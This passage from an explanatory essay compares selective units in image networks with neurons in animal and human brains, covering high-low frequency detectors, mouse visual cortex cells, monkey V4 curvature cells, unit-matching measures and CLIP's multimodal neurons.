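Martin then tried to repeat the 2014 experiment and couldn't. None of his trained networks had a unit with a gap above 0.5, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. Networks with long short-term memory, a more powerful kind of recurrent unit, got 98 per cent of seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary completely right, compared with about 20 per cent for the 2014 networks, yet had no units selective for words or letters. The most selective unit in all his experiments, with a gap of 0.498, was in an untrained network whose random starting weights he had drawn from the same wide range as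 in 2014.

This was not an exact replication, because networks with the original training settings learned nothing in Martin's software. The 2014 result may be real but depend on those settings. If so, it is a poor basis for a general rule about why some networks have perfectly selective units and others don't.

Gale and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the recurrent networks were much smaller. Martin adds that the letters in those experiments never varied. Every "a" switched on the same input units, so a unit could respond to every "a" in the same way.

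One of his own experiments fits this explanation. He trained ordinary networks, which see one picture at a time, on handwritten digits, and added four bright pixels in a fixed place to every picture of certain digits. Twelve of roughly 30,000 units then separated one digit perfectly from all the others, and each of the twelve responded to a digit that had the added pixels. These networks never had to hold two things at once, but the added pixels were identical in every picture of those digits. The 1,241 photographs of monarchs, which show the butterfly from any side with its wings open or closed, have no such identical cue.

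## Image-network detectors compared with neurons in living brains

Gale and colleagues scored units against the categories of a photograph collection, so their results depend on which categories people had chosen. Comparing networks with brains avoids this problem, because if the same odd feature appears in a trained network and in an animal's brain, labels can't be the reason. The animal never had any. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested that networks might even reveal features that nobody had yet found in a brain. They wrote that one such success would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, their claim that different networks learn similar features. Some neuroscientists had suggested the high-low frequency detector to them as a candidate.

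### Fine texture beside smooth

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. It is high for feathers and low for an out-of-focus lawn. Layer 3a of InceptionV1 has 15 units that fire where an area of high frequency borders one of low frequency. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues examined these units with computed pictures, photographs and drawn patterns.

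Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of these units showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head or the lattice of a microphone. But the unit also fired for watermark text and for brushed metal next to a shiny screen. It therefore responds to the change in texture, whether or not an object ends there. The drawn patterns varied in the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle, much as the curve detectors do.

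The weights show how the units work. Their strongest inputs from the layer before fall into two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse or smooth texture, and all the detectors draw on the same two groups. Write F for the activity of the fine group and S for that of the smooth group. A detector for fine texture on the left then computes roughly

total = (F_left − F_right) + (S_right − S_left)

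If, to use made-up numbers, each texture detector has an activation of 8 for its matching texture and 1 for the other, feathers on the left and a blurred lawn on the right give (8 − 1) + (8 − 1) = 14. Swapping the two sides gives −14, which ReLU turns into 0. Feathers on both sides give 7 − 7 = 0.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest weights from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Unit 345 responds to a vertical border whichever side has the fine texture.

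Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also found the same two groups of inputs, arranged on opposite sides, in the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had been unable to show the same circuit in two networks, so this is progress on universality, though only for a simple feature and only in convolutional networks.

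### Cells with two halves in mouse visual cortex

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described cells that resemble these detectors. They wanted to know how much a picture can change before a cell in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, stops responding to it. They did not set out to test the suggestion in *Zoom In*.

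On the first day of a two-day experiment, awake mice saw 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of cells through a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium. Overnight, the team trained a small image network to predict each cell's response. Across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and real responses to new photographs was 0.71 after correcting for noise.

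The team then used this stand-in to compute, for each cell, the picture with the highest predicted response, as feature visualization does for a unit. It also computed 20 more pictures per cell that differed from one another as much as possible but still reached at least 85 per cent of that response. On the second day, the team showed the computed pictures to the same mice.

For many cells, the 20 pictures had a common form. In one part of the cell's receptive field the pattern stayed fixed, while the other part could hold any piece cut from a certain texture. The real cells confirmed this:

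| Pictures shown to the mice | Response of the real cells |
| --- | --- |
| The 20 varied pictures | 75% of the response to the best picture |
| Random changes to the best picture, smaller than those in the varied pictures | 55% of the response to the varied pictures |
| Photographs closer to the best picture than the varied pictures are | 63% of the response to the varied pictures |
| Texture over the whole receptive field | 31% of the response to the varied pictures |
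| One fixed part and one texture part | 86% of the response to the varied pictures |

The two halves do not seem to come from the image network that made the pictures, because the team got similar results with another network design and another way of computing the pictures. The real cells' weak response to a texture over the whole field is better evidence, because it was measured directly rather than predicted by a network.

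The texture half also had a higher frequency, meaning finer patterns, than the fixed half in about 77 per cent of 1,200 cells, while only about 5 per cent showed the opposite. The team also filled bird outlines and their backgrounds with different stripes. According to the model, 99.1 per cent of the cells respond most to pieces of these images that contain a border, and 39.2 per cent respond most to a border where only the frequency of the stripes changes. Ding and colleagues write that this result closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors.

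High-low frequency detectors resemble these mouse cells only loosely. The smooth side of a detector responds to low frequencies in general, but the coarse, fixed half of a mouse cell responds to a particular pattern. When the team replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55 per cent. The predicted responses also depend only weakly on frequency, with a median correlation of 0.09 for the texture half and −0.14 for the fixed half. The team ran the tests with striped birds on the model, not on mice.

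It is also unclear whether the mouse builds its detectors as the network does. Schubert and colleagues could read every weight in the network. Ding and colleagues used a separate dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with an electron-microscope map of its connections. They compared 706 connected pairs of cells with pairs that came close to each other without connecting. The receiving cells tolerated more variation in the picture than their inputs did, and the difference was slightly larger for connected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on their index). This fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that tolerant cells pool the output of less tolerant ones. It doesn't show that, as in the network, one group of cells for fine texture and another for coarse texture feed opposite halves of the receptive field.

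The prediction therefore came partly true. Mouse cortex has cells that detect borders between fine and coarse texture, which few people would have looked for, but nobody had predicted how such cells should respond or how common they should be. A list of network features that neuroscientists looked for in brains and did not find would also help in judging how impressive this finding is.

### Curves in monkeys, and pictures made for living cells

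In 2001, before curve detectors were found in image networks, Pasupathy and Connor reported that many cells in area V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system, respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on a shape's outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right. The curve units of InceptionV1 also respond to curves at particular angles, but unlike the V4 cells, they don't seem to distinguish bulges from notches. Filling in a drawn curve hardly changes their activation, so an arch at the top of a disc and an arch-shaped notch cut into its underside should excite them about equally.

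Counts of network units and brain cells aren't directly comparable. InceptionV1 applies each filter at every position in the image, so one unit corresponds to many cells, each covering a different patch of the visual field. Its ten curve units would correspond to far more than ten V4 cells. The same problem applies to the six lamp units found in 2014 and to any argument about how many grandmother cells a network has.

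In 2019 two groups made images to excite cells in monkeys' visual cortex, much as feature visualization does for units in image networks. Nobody can compute how a living cell's firing changes with each pixel, so Ponce and colleagues used trial and error instead of following a gradient. A generator network produced pictures, a monkey looked at them while electrodes recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, and a genetic algorithm made new pictures from those that had excited the cell most. The results were dreamlike mixtures, some resembling faces, and they often excited the cells more than any photograph did. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an image network to predict the responses of V4 cells, then used the predictions to compute pictures, which drove many recording sites beyond the range of responses that photographs had produced.

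Bashivan's experiment is a hard test of a network's features, because the predictions held for pictures unlike any the monkeys would normally see. But the group fitted a weighted mixture of many units to each recording site. An accurate fit shows that the layer contains the information needed to predict a site's response, but not that any one unit resembles any one cell.

These methods also get around one of the main limits of recordings. A researcher can run every picture in ImageNet through every unit of a network, but can record from a living cell for only a few hours. Ding and colleagues used their model to screen 41 million pieces of photographs, and only 0.006 per cent were predicted to excite a cell as strongly as the computed pictures. An ordinary recording session would almost certainly have missed them, so the picture that excites a cell most may never be shown to it.

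### Whether single units line up with single cells

Matching individual units and cells needs a measure that is sensitive to which unit does what. Many common measures aren't. They ask whether two systems find the same pictures similar, and they give the same answer after any rotation of the units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by Khosla and Williams, introduces a measure that does change. Write xᵢ for the list of responses that unit i of one system gives to a set of pictures, and yⱼ for the responses of unit j in the other. The distance is

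d = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

Here P specifies how much of each unit to pair with each unit of the other system. Every unit within a system must have the same total weight, but that weight can be split among units of the other system, so the two systems may have different numbers of units.

The two units in the earlier example have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) for a lamp and a bed. A second system with the same units in the opposite order is at distance 0 from the first. Rotating the units by 45 degrees changes their activations to (2.8, −2.8) and (2.8, 2.8), which puts them at a distance of about 3.1 from the first system, although they carry the same information.

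Khosla and Williams found that the units of separately trained networks match each other better than chance, even when the networks differ in design and training images. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025). They found that representational axes agree between individuals, between networks, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) treats it as established that, for vision and hearing, native units line up more reliably than randomly rotated ones.

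This counts against the idea that single units are arbitrary. It is better evidence than a unit's name, since no person has to decide what the unit means, but it does not show that a given unit matches a particular neuron in the brain. The comparison is with a random rotation, which is easy to beat, as it was when Network Dissection rotated AlexNet. Some of the brain data also come from scanners, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which describes agreement between "single units, filters, or voxels". A voxel is a small block of tissue with a great many neurons, so a match between a filter and a voxel is weak evidence about single cells.

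Researchers are still studying why the axes agree at all. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks also develop units for particular categories, even though nothing matters to them in the way that faces and food matter to people. It proposes that functions such as ReLU, which treat each unit separately, make some axes better for the task than others. *Contravariance Theory* attributes the shared axes to the demands of the task. The two explanations are compatible, and the first fits the finding by Godfrey and colleagues that ReLU rules out free rotation of a layer.

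Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared single units with mixtures of units that they chose rather than drew at random. They grouped pictures that produce similar patterns of activity and used the centre of each group's patterns as a mixture. They scored each unit and mixture by the average similarity of the five pictures that excite it most, measured with another image network. In a ResNet, the mixtures scored higher than the units.

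They then applied the method to two sets of recordings from monkeys. One had 449 sites and 1,379 pictures, and the other had 159 cells from a face area and 2,100 faces. The mixtures again did better than single cells, including on a version of Borowski's task in which a program replaced the human participants. An earlier analysis of the 159 cells had concluded that individual neurons carry separate, nameable properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues found that mixtures matched such properties more closely. In brain scans of people, the mixtures also carried over from one person to another better than voxels did.

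Their score agrees only moderately with human judgement, and only in the early layers of the network they checked. It also uses just five pictures per direction, the kind of evidence that Agrawal and colleagues warned about in 2014. A bigger problem is that the mixtures scored higher than the units even in untrained networks, so part of their advantage does not come from learning.

In both the brain data and the networks, single units do better than random mixtures of units and worse than well-chosen ones. Fel and colleagues connect their continuous representation of curves to an old idea in visual neuroscience, that a coordinated group of neurons represents a feature. If that is right for curves, a network and a brain could both represent the whole loop of angles but divide it among their units at different points. Comparing them unit by unit would then make them look less alike than they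 are.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) cites work in which network units predicted brain neurons much better than the neurons predicted the units. Networks may have many units with no counterpart in the brain. Some of the gap could also come from the brain recordings, which are noisy and cover few cells.

### The Spider-Man unit

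The closest artificial match to the Jennifer Aniston neuron is in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match internet images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder that respond to a person or character in several forms. They compared one of these units with the Halle Berry neuron of 2005 and with a face unit in InceptionV1.

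| | Photographs | Drawings | Written words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halle Berry neuron | Berry, also in costume | A drawing of Berry | "Halle Berry" |
| CLIP unit 244 | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | Comics, spider-themed icons | "spider" and others |
| InceptionV1 unit 483 | Faces in general | No significant response | No significant response |

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP with the 2005 recordings because some of its units respond both to pictures of something and to its name, which no earlier unit in an image network was known to do. They also found other parallels. CLIP has a *Star Wars* unit, and one patient had a *Star Wars* neuron. CLIP has no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the series *Friends* responds to her.

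Each of these units responds to many related things. Besides Spider-Man, unit 244 responds to spiders, the word "spider", and heroes and villains from half a century of films and comics, who must number in the dozens. The unit for Donald Trump also responds to Mike Pence, Steve Bannon, "Make America Great Again" hats and references to the border wall. The team labelled by hand about 650 pictures from across the unit's range of activation. Among those that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent related to Trump, and his associates activated it less strongly. As with the curve detectors, this measures precision but not recall.

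By Bowers's definition, the Trump unit is not a grandmother cell, because it also helps to represent other people. CLIP has no separate unit for most of the people it recognises, and Goh and colleagues say that the Trump unit helps to represent Pence by responding more weakly. They reject the label "grandmother neuron" because the units also respond to associated things, and they worry that "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the units. They prefer to think of each unit as a topic, like the topics that language models learn from words.

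The neurons recorded in patients may be more like CLIP's units than the label "grandmother cell" suggests. The Aniston neuron also responded to a co-star, and probably to dozens of other things. But a patient saw around a hundred pictures in a session, while Goh and colleagues could search millions for each unit. This difference in testing partly explains why the list of associations is longer for CLIP than for the patient.

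The two systems also differ in how they respond to written words. When Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" eight times across photographs of other things, CLIP classified 95.4 per cent of them as waste containers. Dollar signs led it to classify 36.4 per cent as piggy banks. A person who sees the word "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua still sees a dog. In CLIP, the written word and the pictured object both contribute to the same classification, whereas the human cells may serve memory more than recognition. Goh and colleagues quoted Quian Quiroga on the transformation from visual shapes to concepts but left out the part about memory as less relevant, although it is quite relevant to judging how alike the two kinds of neuron are.

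Units of this sort are common in CLIP but don't account for everything it can recognise. In a sample of 50 from the layer, 76 per cent had a clear meaning, 18 per cent had several unrelated ones, and 6 per cent made no sense to the researchers. Different versions of the model have units for different people, and Trump was the only person for whom the team found a unit in all of them. According to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's own summary of the work, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco unit, or a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city", but found neither. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many units, or in some more complicated shape.
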